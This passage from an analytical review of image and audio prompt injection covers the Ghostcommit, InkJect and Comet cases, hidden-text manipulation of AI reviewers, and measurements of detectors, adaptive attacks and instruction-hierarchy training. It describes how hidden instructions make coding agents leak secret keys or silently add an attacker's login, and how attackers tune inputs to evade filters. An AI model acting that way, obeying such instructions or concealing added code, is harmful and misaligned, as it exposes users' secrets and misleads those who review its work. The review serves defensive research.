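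Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and published on 21 October. It doesn't mention a reply or a fix. Brave had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaw. The evidence is one video, which doesn't show how often the attack works. Attacks using faint text often failed on GPT-4-turbo, so the same image may have failed on Comet in other attempts.

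The same post describes a flaw in another browser, Fellou, that is sometimes cited alongside the Comet one but didn't involve images. Whenever a user asked the assistant to go to a page, Fellou sent the page's visible text to its language model, and the model followed instructions in that text.

### A PNG in a code repository

Programmers increasingly give AI agents access to GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes agents that sort bug reports, review proposed changes or write code, and notes that some have access to a command line and to passwords or access keys. An attacker who gets a file into a project may be able to instruct all of these agents.

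Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, disclosed such an attack on 11 July 2026 and called it Ghostcommit. They describe it in *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attack has two stages.

First, the attacker submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. It contains a PNG image and a text file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read to learn a project's conventions. The text file contains nothing harmful and only refers the agent to the image, which contains the attacker's instructions. Human reviewers seldom open an image attached to a code change, and automated reviewers such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default, so the attacker doesn't need to make the writing in the image faint.

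The second stage may come much later, when a developer asks an agent for a routine piece of code. The agent reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows the instructions. It copies the project's secret keys into the new code as a list of numbers. Software that scans code for leaked passwords doesn't recognise the numbers. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker can turn the numbers back into the keys.

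Both stages depend on people not checking closely what they accept or publish. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public projects and found that 73 per cent of the accepted ones had received no substantive review from a person or a program. This figure probably overstates an outsider's chances of avoiding review, because many of those changes would have come from regular developers whom the others trust. The attack also requires the developer to publish the generated code without asking why a routine module contains a long list of numbers.

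The most informative result compares coding tools running the same model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet read the picture and copied out the secrets when it ran in Cursor or Google's Antigravity. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same instructions but refused to follow them, explaining that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

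Malwarebytes and NSFOCUS both conclude that the tool matters more than the model. The comparison supports this for the tools tested, though neither company says how many runs it is based on. A model's training may still matter, because Claude Code apparently let the model read the instructions, and the model then declined to follow them. Claude Code's system instructions may have changed the model's response without blocking access to the secrets. If so, a better-worded attack might still succeed in Claude Code.

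NSFOCUS calls Ghostcommit an "incident" in its title but describes no victim. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the researchers told the affected companies, but does not say how any of them responded.

### InkJect

On 1 July 2026, ten days before Ghostcommit, the Israeli security company DeepKeep (2026) announced a similar attack called InkJect. The attacker again puts a picture in a public code repository, and the instruction takes effect when a developer asks a model to build something based on that repository. NSFOCUS's description of Ghostcommit as the first practical attack of its kind is therefore doubtful.

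DeepKeep's press release describes only one test, in which a developer asked for a basic information page for a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use, and didn't mention it. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. It says that success rates varied between them and that it told OpenAI and Anthropic.

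The press release omits the success rates, the number of attempts and the companies' replies. It also doesn't name the coding tool, which Ghostcommit suggests could determine whether an attack succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might well be susceptible in one tool and refuse in another, so a list of susceptible models is of little use to a developer.

DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, claims that the company manipulated models that would have refused the same attack in typed text. This is the most important claim in the announcement, since it would mean that the models' defences don't cover images. Testing it would require giving the models the same instruction many times, both as text and as an image, and the press release includes no such comparison. Balakrishnan and colleagues made this comparison for jailbreaks and found that two leading models resisted the images better than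 the typed requests. Their result doesn't refute DeepKeep's claim, but it is a reason to want success rates for both forms of the attack.

Other parts of the announcement are exaggerated. DeepKeep calls InkJect a new class of vulnerability and says academics have published little more than one paper on it. But Greshake and colleagues had already put an instruction in an image in 2023, and many academic papers have followed. DeepKeep also gives white text on a white background as an example of its technique. The two shades must have differed slightly, as they did in Goodside's image, because no model could read text whose pixels were identical to the background.

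DeepKeep sells protection against this kind of attack. Its example is believable because it closely resembles Ghostcommit, but the press release isn't enough to judge how reliable the attack is.

### Whether the companies fixed the flaws

The accounts of these four cases leave much the same gap.

| Case | Product or model | What the attacker gained | Told the company | Fix reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
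| Image scaling, August 2025 | Gemini CLI and five other services | Calendar data, by email | Listed as a disclosure | None |
| Faint screenshot text, October 2025 | Comet | Use of the browser's tools | 1 October 2025 | None |
| InkJect, July 2026 | Two OpenAI and two Anthropic models | An administrator account | Yes, no date given | None |
| Ghostcommit, July 2026 | Cursor and Antigravity | Secret keys, in published code | Yes, no date given | None |

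The companies may have fixed some of these flaws without announcing it, and researchers don't always update an old post. So the table is no evidence that the same files would still work today.

An attack through typed text had a better-documented outcome. In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions in a Google Calendar invitation could take over Gemini when the user asked for a summary of the day. According to Search Engine Journal, the instructions made Gemini wait until the user typed a word such as "thanks", then open the windows of a real flat and turn on its boiler. The researchers had told Google in February, and by the time they published, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, checks on links and software to detect injected instructions.

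The confirmations would also help against an instruction in a picture, because they apply to the action however the instruction arrived. But they protect only products that use them. In the same month that Nassi and colleagues published, Trail of Bits stole calendar data through another Google assistant whose confirmations were turned off.

### What people have done outside research

Many people have tried to manipulate language models for their own benefit, and most known cases involve typed text. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found scientific preprints from 14 institutions with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to write a favourable review. Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 such manuscripts. Some authors claimed the instructions were a trap for reviewers who secretly used AI. Lin rejected this explanation because a trap would more naturally tell the model not to review the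 paper, whereas these instructions asked for praise.

Federico Torrielli and colleagues added hidden instructions to 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Search Engine Journal, the instructions to review a paper favourably worked more than 98 per cent of the time on both.

Job applicants also hide material in their CVs. Mohan Zhang and co-authors searched 196,682 real CVs and found hidden material in about 1 per cent, which they consider a low estimate. More than 90 per cent of these cases contained only blocks of keywords meant to make the candidate look suitable, which is closer to false evidence than to prompt injection. That leaves fewer than about 200 CVs with an instruction to the model.

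In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion containing a message in white three-point type, which instructed any AI model that processed it to agree with the filing. The court noticed the unusual amount of white space on the page, and Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned the man in August. The judge found that the attempt had failed but that this didn't excuse it. The man told the news site 404 Media that he had been checking whether the court used AI.

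Microsoft's security researchers looked at web links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 injection attempts by 31 companies. Each link was behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened an assistant with a prefilled request that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of these instructions may have reached users' assistants, but the count doesn't show how many assistants stored them.

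These cases are good evidence of motive, but weaker evidence about images than they might appear. A PDF or word-processor file usually has a text layer, which stores the characters separately from their size and colour. Software that extracts the text gets three-point white letters as easily as large black ones, and the language model receives them as ordinary typed text, without having to read an image.

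Turning the page into an image would remove much of this text. Pure white letters on pure white paper disappear. Even in black, three-point type would be about four pixels high at 100 pixels per inch, and the experiments with font sizes suggest that models struggle to read text that small. Someone who wanted a model to read the text in the image would have to make the letters larger and slightly different in colour from the paper, which would also make them easier for a person to notice.

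None of these accounts from security companies, researchers or the press describes a confirmed incident in which an image or a recording carried the instruction, though such incidents may still have occurred.

### Why an incident could go unseen

The known cases were discovered because someone could find the text. Microsoft could read the instructions in the links, and the court noticed gaps on a page. A search of a code repository for suspicious phrases won't find words inside a PNG unless the software also runs OCR on every image, and DeepKeep claims that its distorted text got past OCR. An adversarial perturbation contains no words, so a text search can't find it.

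Victims might not suspect an attack either. If a model overlooks a tumour or recommends a poor product, the obvious explanation is an ordinary mistake, since models often make them. A stolen key is more noticeable, but the thief may wait months to use it, and the owner would have many other possible leaks to consider before suspecting an image in an old pull request.

Even an investigator who suspects a particular file may find nothing wrong with it. In an image-scaling attack, the instruction appears only in the shrunken copy, which the service has probably deleted. To see it, the investigator would have to shrink the original by exactly the same method, which the company may have changed since. A spoken command is even harder to investigate because there may never have been a file. If the assistant doesn't keep its audio, the only evidence is a record of an action that the user doesn't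 remember requesting.

Another, simpler explanation for the lack of confirmed incidents is that attackers rarely bother with images or sound. Typed text is easier to write and test, and it already works on many systems. A job applicant who can hide words in the text layer of a CV has no reason to learn how a recruiter's software shrinks pictures. Attackers would have more reason to switch if companies got better at filtering text but left images unchecked, as the code-review tools in the Ghostcommit tests did.

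The available evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. To confirm an incident, an investigator would need the original file, the processed copy that reached the model, and a log showing that the agent's behaviour changed after it received that copy. Companies that run agents could keep all three, though storing every screenshot and recording would create a privacy risk.

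## Measurements of filters and detectors

Most prompt injection filters are designed to check typed text. They are usually small classifiers, trained on injected and harmless passages, that flag suspicious text before it reaches the language model. Images and audio reach the model through an encoder instead, so a text filter doesn't check them. The automated code reviewers in the Ghostcommit tests had the same gap because they skipped images.

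### Converting everything to text

An obvious fix is to run OCR on every image and speech recognition on every recording, then pass the resulting text to the text filter. This should catch instructions that are clearly printed in large letters or plainly spoken, but it misses a lot.

The converter and the model are different networks and may read the same file differently. DeepKeep claims, for example, that InkJect's distorted letters got past OCR. They may also receive different versions of an image, since in an image-scaling attack the writing appears only in the shrunken copy. A service can avoid that mismatch by running OCR on the copy the model receives, but OCR still has nothing to extract from a perturbation that contains no words or from NVIDIA's picture puzzles.

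A stricter design gives the model only the extracted words, as older voice assistants did. A perturbation aimed at the model's own encoder then has no effect, but an attacker can instead target the software that extracts the words, as Carlini and Wagner did with DeepSpeech. This design also discards what the user wanted examined, such as the tumour on a medical scan, a speaker's tone or the noise of a car engine.

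A filter that receives the right words must still recognise them as an attack. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors, some for text and some for images, on six published attacks against web agents. One was the 2024 attack that altered a product image so that a captioning model would write the attacker's instruction. Because captioning converts the image to text, this attack directly tests the approach of filtering converted text. Of 298 captions, 94 contained an explicit instruction. The best text detector, PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage contains a malicious instruction, flagged 40 per cent of those 94 and none of the rest. Overall, it caught about 13 per cent of the altered images.

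The result was even clearer for pop-ups, where PromptArmor flagged 1 per cent of the texts and GPT-4o flagged 75 per cent of the screenshots. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure on text to extra wording that obscures the instruction, and the success on images to the way a pop-up changes the look of a page. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect, but converting the pop-ups to text seems to have removed most of the evidence of an attack. The text detector did better than GPT-4o on another attack, which adds nearly transparent form fields to a page. It caught 92 per cent of explicit instructions, while GPT-4o with screenshots caught 78 per cent.

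### Compression, resizing and noise

A perturbation depends on precise values of pixels or sound samples, so it may stop working if the file changes slightly. JPEG compression, for instance, discards fine detail that people hardly notice. A service can apply such changes to every file without deciding which ones are malicious.

In the 2025 experiments that used altered images to change the tone of an answer, MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers to the altered images 44 per cent of the time. JPEG compression cut this to 23 per cent, close to the 18 per cent for clean images. Compression barely helped when the researchers put the perturbation in a visible patch instead, lowering the rate from 54 to 52 per cent. Redrawing the whole picture with an image generator cut the patch's rate to 25 per cent. The researchers describe added random noise as about as effective as compression, but they report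 positive answers rising to 66 per cent with noise, so either the figure or the description is probably wrong.

An attacker who expects these changes can include them in the optimisation. Yang and colleagues optimised their images over rotated, rescaled and blurred copies, and Carlini and Wagner made recordings that survived noise or MP3 compression. To do so, Carlini and Wagner had to make their alterations louder, and so somewhat easier to notice. These defences do little against readable text, which stays readable after mild compression.

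The same fragility can help detect an attack. A detector can compare the model's output before and after a small change to the file, and flag the file if the outputs differ greatly. JailGuard does this with several altered copies of an image. In WAInjectBench, it flagged 7 per cent of malicious images and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on their AudioHijack recordings. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

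- They adapted WaveGuard, a detector for speech recognisers, which distorts a recording by resampling, filtering and similar methods. The AUC was below 0.6 for every distortion. They suggest that these methods don't remove changes disguised as echo.
- They hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how far its predictions shifted. The AUC was 0.71 to 0.85, and hiding fewer tokens worked better.

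The second method is clearly better than chance but hard to use. At the threshold where its rate of missed attacks equalled its rate of false alarms on harmless recordings, both rates were between 21 and 36 per cent. The WaveGuard result may understate the performance of the original tool, which compares transcripts. Chen and colleagues had to replace that comparison because an audio-language model answers requests instead of transcribing them.

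### Guard models that take images

A guard model is a separate model that judges whether an image or recording contains an attack. It can use layout and appearance, which are lost when the input is converted to text. The table shows how the five image detectors in WAInjectBench performed on four of the attacks. The last column is the false positive rate, the share of harmless images that the detector flagged.

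| Detector | Pop-ups | Posts with instructions | Altered pixels across a page | Altered product image | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 75% | 93% | 0% | 3% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with extra training | 58% | 57% | 6% | 9% | 9.3% |
| JailGuard | 8% | 4% | 5% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Classifier on CLIP vectors | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 0.3% |
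| Flagged by any of the five | 85% | 100% | 13% | 29% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o did well on attacks that a person could see but missed almost all subtle perturbations. Combining the detectors helped, but nearly one in seven harmless images then triggered an alarm. When Liu and colleagues required most detectors to agree, they eliminated the false alarms but also lost nearly all the correct detections.

Detectors trained on one kind of attack get better at catching it but generalize poorly to others. A simple text classifier trained on one attack, which plants instructions in forum posts, caught 90 per cent of new examples of that attack but no examples of any other. Some image classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks but flagged up to 20 per cent of harmless screenshots.

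*SnapGuard* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need a large model. It combines simple statistics about how much detail a screenshot contains with an OCR search for phrases that urge the reader to act. Its developers set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of harmless images. If the errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 screenshots during a task has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Similar screenshots probably produce similar errors, so the real chance should be lower, but some tasks would then fail every time.

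Instructions that look legitimate are harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard and several other defences on the AdaptiveVPI pop-ups, which imitate routine notices and conceal where the button leads. One of these defences, WARD, is a small guard model that takes the user's task, the screenshot and the page's code as input. In tests with the browser-use agent, WARD stopped all of VPI-Bench's openly harmful pop-ups. Attacks using the imitation notices succeeded 87 to 92 per cent of the time with WARD running, almost as often as with no defence.

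Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero. But the retrained guard also flagged 39 per cent of harmless notices for the screenshot-only agent and 77 per cent for the browser-use agent, up from about 1 per cent. On harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, the rate rose from zero to more than 40 per cent. The guard seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Even a better guard could hardly avoid this using screenshots alone, because a genuine sign-in request and a fake one can look identical. Telling them apart requires knowing where the button leads.

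The zero is also less impressive than it looks. It applies to the fixed versions of the pages, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention testing the retrained guard on pages held out of its training set or trying new attacks on it.

### Checking the answer or the next action

Another approach is to check whether the model's response fits the user's request, regardless of how the injected instruction reached the model. In principle, this works equally well for text, images and sound.

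Chen and colleagues had an audio-language model compare its own response with the user's original request. This self-review caught 28 per cent of attacks and flagged 4 per cent of harmless responses. It did better on openly malicious behaviour, but almost never caught recordings that made the model refuse to help or claim it couldn't hear, because both are believable replies to an ordinary request. Self-review also doesn't help if the model can't detect that its answer is false, as with most of the models in the oncology tests.

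Chen and colleagues also tried warning the model by adding examples of harmless and injected inputs to its prompt. For most of the misbehaviours, this lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points. Hou and colleagues had found similarly uneven results when they told models to ignore competing spoken questions.

Software can check each action an agent proposes before carrying it out. DeAction, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, gives a guard model the screenshot, the user's task, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action, and blocks actions that don't serve the task. It lowered the success rate of the fixed AdaptiveVPI attacks from 89 to 70 per cent for the browser-use agent and from 92 to 61 per cent for the screenshot-only agent. It was best at blocking clicks on offers of notifications or a browser extension, which are plainly unrelated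 to finding a cheap television. A request to sign in again is much harder to rule out, since the task might require it.

DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot-only agent, on ten clean pages and ten with an ordinary cookie banner. If every alarm stopped the task, the browser-use agent would be nearly unusable. Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on a small open model instead of its original guard model, so DeAction might make fewer mistakes with the original.

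### Checking the model's internal activity

The AudioHijack recordings worked partly by drawing the model's attention away from the user's request. Chen and colleagues used this to detect them. For each reply, they recorded how much attention the generated tokens gave to the recording and to the user's request, in every layer and attention head. They then took the difference:

$$D_{attn} = W_{data} - W_{ctx}$$

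Here $W_{data}$ lists the attention weights for the recording and $W_{ctx}$ lists those for the request. A high value in one position means a particular head attended mostly to the recording. Chen and colleagues compressed this long list into a few numbers and trained a simple classifier to separate attacks from harmless recordings.

The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were real attacks, was 0.98. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 0.93. These were by far the best results of any countermeasure tested.

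Chen and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows about the detector. When they optimised the recordings to draw less attention, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, which means the share of attacks it missed rose from 7 to 31 per cent. The attack success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. The attacker therefore has to give up some attack strength to avoid detection, but on these figures the tradeoff favours the attacker. They changed only one setting of their attack, and a more determined attacker could include the detector in the optimisation.

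Only someone who runs the model can read its attention weights, so a company that builds a product on another company's service usually can't use this method. The detector also relies on a side effect of one attack. An ordinary spoken instruction might not shift attention in the same way, and a user who asks for a word-for-word transcript presumably wants the model to attend mostly to the recording.

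### Separating the voices

If an attacker speaks over the user, a defender can try to separate the two voices. Liu and colleagues, who studied commands hidden under a user's speech, built CADV to do this. It works in three steps:

- A neural network splits the recording into a main voice and a weaker second track. CADV ignores the second track if it is close to silent.
- Another network turns each track into a vector that represents the speaker's voice. If the vectors differ enough, CADV treats the tracks as coming from different people. The threshold depends on how loud the second track is.
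- A speech recogniser transcribes the second track. CADV discards laughter, interjections and very short transcripts.

CADV blocks the request only if the second track passes all three checks. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it suits a device that several people share.

Liu and colleagues report detection rates of up to 96 per cent. Across their ten disguises, CADV lowered the average attack success rate from 49 to 14 per cent. Results varied a lot between disguises.

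| Disguise | Attack success without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Fast speech | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 34.0% |

The 34 per cent success rate for DolphinAttack is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Liu and colleagues describe CADV as especially good at detecting this attack, and they report detection rates above 80 per cent for several attack types. If CADV had blocked more than 80 per cent of the DolphinAttack commands, fewer than 20 per cent could have succeeded. The two measurements may come from different sets of recordings.

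To measure false positives, Liu and colleagues combined harmless requests with background noise recorded in six places and ran 200 trials for each place. CADV wrongly flagged none of the trials with station noise, at most 1.5 per cent with traffic, bus or park noise, 14 per cent with cafeteria noise and 35 per cent with meeting noise. The meeting noise came from a small room with several people talking at once, and CADV cannot distinguish a colleague's remark from speech meant for the device. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases but admit that frequent questions would be a burden.

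An attacker could defeat the voice comparison by replaying the user's words or cloning their voice. Liu and colleagues list both as limitations and leave testing them to later work. CADV would also probably miss the AudioHijack recordings, which alter a single recording without adding a second voice. CADV suits live commands better than uploaded files, because the second speaker in a recorded interview or podcast is part of what the user wants summarised.

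### When attacks are rare

Because most files that people give an assistant are harmless, even a false positive rate of 4 per cent can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a service receives 10,000 clips, of which 10 are malicious. Self-review would catch 28 per cent of the 10, or about 3, and wrongly flag 4 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 400. Only about one alarm in 140 would be a real attack.

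In general, if $\pi$ is the share of files that are malicious, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

When $\pi$ is small, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. If the self-review detected every injection, it would still raise 40 false alarms for every real one.

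The table shows the same calculation for other detectors. Chen and colleagues report precision for the attention detector instead of a false positive rate. If they tested equal numbers of attacks and harmless recordings, the false positive rate was about 1.9 per cent at first and 7.7 per cent under the adaptive attack.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
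| Self-review of audio | 3 | 400 |
| Attention detector | 9 | 190 |
| Attention detector, adaptive attack | 7 | 770 |
| CADV in a meeting, at its best detection rate | 10 | 3,500 |
| GPT-4o on screenshots of pop-ups | 8 | 28 |

GPT-4o shows some promise at detecting attacks that people can see, since many services would find it worthwhile to check 36 alarms to find 8 attacks. However, its false positive rate is based on only 2 false alarms in 722 harmless screenshots. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 100 false alarms instead of 28.

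Most of these studies are too small to establish the very low false positive rates that a busy service needs. For half of the self-review's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.03 per cent. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 10,000 harmless clips with no false alarms. In the AdaptiveVPI tests, the detectors raised no alarms on harmless pages, but there were only 60 runs per agent, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

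Checking many parts of a page adds to the problem. In WAInjectBench, the combined text detectors flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless comments and bug reports. The pages held 6.7 such texts on average, so if errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless page is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.7} \approx 0.155$$

Nobody knows the true share of malicious images and recordings. Ten in 10,000 may well be too high, given the lack of confirmed incidents, and a lower share would make every detector's alarms less reliable. The consequences of an alarm also depend on how the service responds to it. An extra question to the user is a minor inconvenience if it is rare, but people who see hundreds of needless warnings may start to approve everything.

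### Attackers who know about the filter

Most of the detection rates above come from fixed attacks, which the attacker prepared without knowing about the filter. A real attacker can often change a blocked file and try again, and adaptive attacks test the filter under those conditions. Security engineers generally assume that attackers know how a defence works, since designs leak and attackers can buy and study products.

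The strongest evidence comes from tests of defences for typed text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time.

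Researchers tested the defences with a loop in which the attacker proposes an input, scores how close it came to working, and changes the most promising attempts for the next round. They ran the loop with gradients, reinforcement learning and a language model that suggested changes, and they also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences tell the model more clearly which text to obey, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

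These results don't directly measure filters for images or sound, but there is reason to expect similar weakness. Nasr and colleagues point out that algorithms that compute attacks on text are still slow and unreliable, so skilled people often do better. With images, by contrast, simple gradient methods broke one published defence after another. An attacker who can alter pixels or sound samples can use these more reliable methods, at least when they have the parameters of the filter or a close copy.

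AdaptiveVPI directly measures how well defences stop attacks through images. An automated attacker, run by a small open model, could change a pop-up's wording and some of its appearance. It had at most ten attempts per page and received the defence's feedback after each one. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed attack | Adaptive | Screenshot-only agent, fixed attack | Adaptive |
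|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not given | 92.0% | not given |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard looked like the best defence by far until the attacker adapted. Even its first result was partly accidental, because it had responded more to a feature of the test pages than to the attack. Nearly all of its alarms came from its measure of visual detail, and for the browser-use agent, plain borders in the screenshots set off most of them.

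Zhang and colleagues emphasise an average success rate of about 92 per cent for the adaptive attacks across all defences. That average is a poor measure of how much adaptation helped, because most of the defences had barely reduced the fixed attack's success rate. The adaptive attacks also sometimes succeeded more often than the fixed attack did with no defence, so some of the gain came from more persuasive pop-ups rather than from evading the filter. Testing the adapted pages on an undefended agent of the same kind would have separated the two effects.

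A little rewriting by hand can be enough to get an injection past a detector. Liu and colleagues reworded the injected forum posts in WAInjectBench to remove explicit instructions but keep the same aim, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70 to 36 per cent. The 70 per cent figure doesn't match the 61 per cent in their main results, but the drop is large either way.

A filter that fails against fixed attacks is weak, but passing shows only that it recognises attacks not designed to evade it. Even a weak adaptive attack, such as the single changed setting in the AudioHijack test, is therefore more informative than a long list of fixed ones, though it gives only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

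### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

Defenders can reply that no security measure stops everyone, and that a filter still makes attacks harder. Many attackers are unskilled or in a hurry. The job applicants and authors who hid white text in their documents would probably have given up if a simple filter had caught them. Failed attempts can also alert the company, which the benchmarks don't measure. In AdaptiveVPI, the attacker received the detector's report after each attempt, but a real service can keep such reports private.

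The measurements partly support this argument. Carlini and Wagner's recordings had to be louder to survive noise or compression, and AudioHijack was slightly less effective when it avoided the attention detector. Against DeAction, the adapted attacks on the browser-use agent succeeded only 43 per cent of the time when the agent had to grant a permission. Filters can also lead attackers to use methods that people notice more easily.

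The added cost can be very small, though, because ten attempts with a small open model cost almost nothing and the attacker pays only once. When Zhang and colleagues reused their adapted pages on two other models, more than 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded against every defence. An attacker could therefore buy or copy the defence and prepare the attack in private, without setting off an alarm at the target. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, arguing that a defence doesn't provide real security if a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it.

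Combining filters would catch more attacks if each filter caught different ones, but it would also produce more false alarms, as the combined detectors in WAInjectBench did. Attackers can also improve their chances by repeating an attack. Even with CADV, attacks succeed 14 per cent of the time on average, and at that rate ten independent attempts have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success, though ten attempts by someone in the same room would be conspicuous.

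## Training, permissions and developers' own figures

Developers also use two defences that, unlike filters, don't depend on recognising an attack. They train models to obey some sources over others, and they restrict what an agent can do so that following a bad instruction causes less harm.

### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's input by priority. The developer's system instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages and finally tool results, such as web pages and emails. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models this way in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for the same kind of training, cites their paper.

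*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to prioritize higher-ranking instructions. A language model rewrites a prompt so that it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. For instance, the system instructions might ask for an answer in English and the rewritten user message for one in French. The model being trained then answers, and a program checks whether the answer follows the higher-ranking instruction. Reinforcement learning makes answers that pass the check more likely.

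The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only on conflicts between system and user instructions. They then tested it on tool results that conflicted with higher-ranking instructions.

| Setup | Conflicts handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 4.4% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 26.6% |
| Reasoning, with the ranking explained in the system instructions | 33.3% |
| After training | 38.7% |

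The training carried over to a source it hadn't covered, but added only about five percentage points. The model still got most of the conflicts wrong, although it scored 84 per cent when the instructions agreed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which other open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites a study in which a claim of expertise was enough to override the ranking.

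To make the source clearer to the model, some researchers add a mark to every token:

$$h_i = e_i + s_{\ell(i)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the ordinary embedding of token $i$, $\ell(i)$ is the rank of its source, and $s$ is a vector the model learns for each rank. The software adds this vector, so an attacker can't remove it by changing the wording. Another method rotates the embeddings of all tokens that count as data. Both methods give the model a clearer signal than a role tag at the start of a passage, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

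The same arithmetic would work for image vectors, because the software can identify which rows came from an image. This would mark the words as coming from an image file, but wouldn't show who wrote them.

### Carrying the training over to pictures and speech

*Seeing Through Conflicts* has the most direct evidence on whether text-only hierarchy training is enough for models that take images. Resistance to attacks improved most with training on images or a mixture of images and text, especially when the model had to combine information from the image and the text. For harmful requests simply printed in a picture, a system prompt already gave much of the protection, and mixed training gave the 4-billion-parameter model its best result. The gains persisted when the attacker had several attempts.

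The training data contained no harmful requests, so what the model learned from harmless conflicts carried over to harmful ones. The tests give some reason to include images in the training, but because they were jailbreaks, they don't show how well a trained model would resist a stranger's instruction in a photo that an innocent user uploads.

Neither of these studies trained a model on speech, which is the hardest input to rank. A ranking only works if each part of the input carries a label for its source. Software can label a web page as a tool result because it fetched the page, and it can label an uploaded recording as a file. It can't separately label the sources in a live microphone feed, which picks up the user, a colleague and a television as one signal.

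A developer can train a model to ignore every command on a web page, but a model that ignored every spoken command would also ignore its user. It has to infer from the sound and meaning of speech who is entitled to give commands, and an attacker can imitate both. CADV, the defence that separates overlapping voices, tries to recover the missing information about who is speaking.

A signal that doesn't come through the audio would be more reliable. An assistant could listen only while the user holds a button, which gives an attacker less time, or ask the user to approve an action on a screen. A spoken "yes" would be much weaker, since the attacker can say that too.

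### What the developers measured

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models, and many of these reports now include attack success rates for prompt injection. The models tested are much newer than those in most academic studies. VentureBeat compared reports from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave injection rates for four kinds of task, OpenAI for one and Google for none. OpenAI and Google have since published results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions.

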